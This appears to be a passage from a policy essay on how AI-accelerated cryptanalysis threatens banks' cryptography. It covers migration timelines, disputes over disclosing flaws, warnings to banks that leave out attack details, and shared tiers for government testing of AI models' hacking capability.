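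A weakness in a cryptographic method can exist before anyone can exploit it. Suppose that breaking a method used to take 2¹²⁸ steps and a new discovery reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack would be 268 million times faster, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a second discovery of the same size reduced the number to 2⁷², the same computer would need about 80 minutes. A bank that waits for a practical attack before it starts replacing the method may therefore get very little notice.

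Replacing cryptographic methods is slow. Guidance written with future quantum computers in mind gives banks until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to new methods and until the end of 2035 to move the rest, according to Milliken and Seers. The Bank of England wants the most systemically important firms to finish sooner. AI could make even those dates too late, and it may also find weaknesses in the new methods, which researchers have studied for less time than the old ones. A bank can prepare for both possibilities by listing where it uses each method and building systems that let it swap methods without rewriting the software.

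Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, has said that its members treat cyber risk as a matter of national security and may disagree on what to do about it. With the cryptography findings, for example, a central bank wants flaws repaired in every country at once, while an intelligence agency may want them left unrepaired so that it can read a foreign government's messages. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, but foreign banks have no say in it.

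Keeping a flaw secret is also risky. In 2017 attackers used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure of the new findings but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Her description of the risk seems right. The NSA's request is easier to understand as an attempt to gain time, which would help if banks learned enough to use it.

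National security concerns hinder joint testing. A detailed result shows which kinds of system a model can break into and how, so sharing it with every FSB member would give other governments a list of targets. The test itself also reveals what the testers know, particularly if they built it from unpatched flaws. The financial officials who meet in Basel can agree that test results should be shared, but they cannot commit their countries' security agencies to release them.

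### How to warn a bank without explaining the attack

A bank usually needs to know only which method to replace, in which systems and by when, not how an attack works. A notice could set a deadline of 1 March for banks to stop using a particular signature method for large payments, without including the mathematics. Software companies already do something similar when they announce an urgent update and hold back the details until most customers have installed it.

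Recipients of the notice still need a reason to believe it, since replacing a signature method could cost a large bank a great deal. The developer could prove its claim through a challenge in which, for instance, the Swiss central bank might encrypt 20 random messages with fresh keys and send only the encrypted versions. The developer could not guess the contents, so if it returned them correctly, the central bank would know that the weakness was real without learning anything about the method of attack. If the attack is still too slow for full-length keys, the central bank could use shorter ones and check whether the developer decrypts the messages much faster than any published technique allows.

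Governments could treat tests of AI models in a similar way. They would agree on a few levels of difficulty, such as taking over a small undefended network or a large defended one, and share only the level a model had reached. Each country would keep its own tasks secret. Testers could exchange old tasks, built on flaws that companies had since repaired, to make sure the levels meant the same thing everywhere.

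Even a short warning that a certain method is weak tells anyone who hears it where to look, and with thousands of AI agents the search might not take long. Whoever issues a notice could list the weak method with four sound ones and tell banks to replace all five, but that would mean up to five times as much work. More realistically, the first notices would go to a few clearing houses, payment systems and software makers, and other firms would hear once a replacement was ready. The choice of recipients would then matter as much as it did with Mythos.

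The FSB could help with this part without seeing any secrets. In April 2025 it finished FIRE, a common format that financial firms can use to report cyber incidents and other operational failures to the authorities. Its use is voluntary, but it lets supervisors in Frankfurt and Singapore ask for the same information in the same order. A similar format for warnings from governments to banks could set in advance who receives them, how urgent each level is and how soon a bank must confirm that it has acted.
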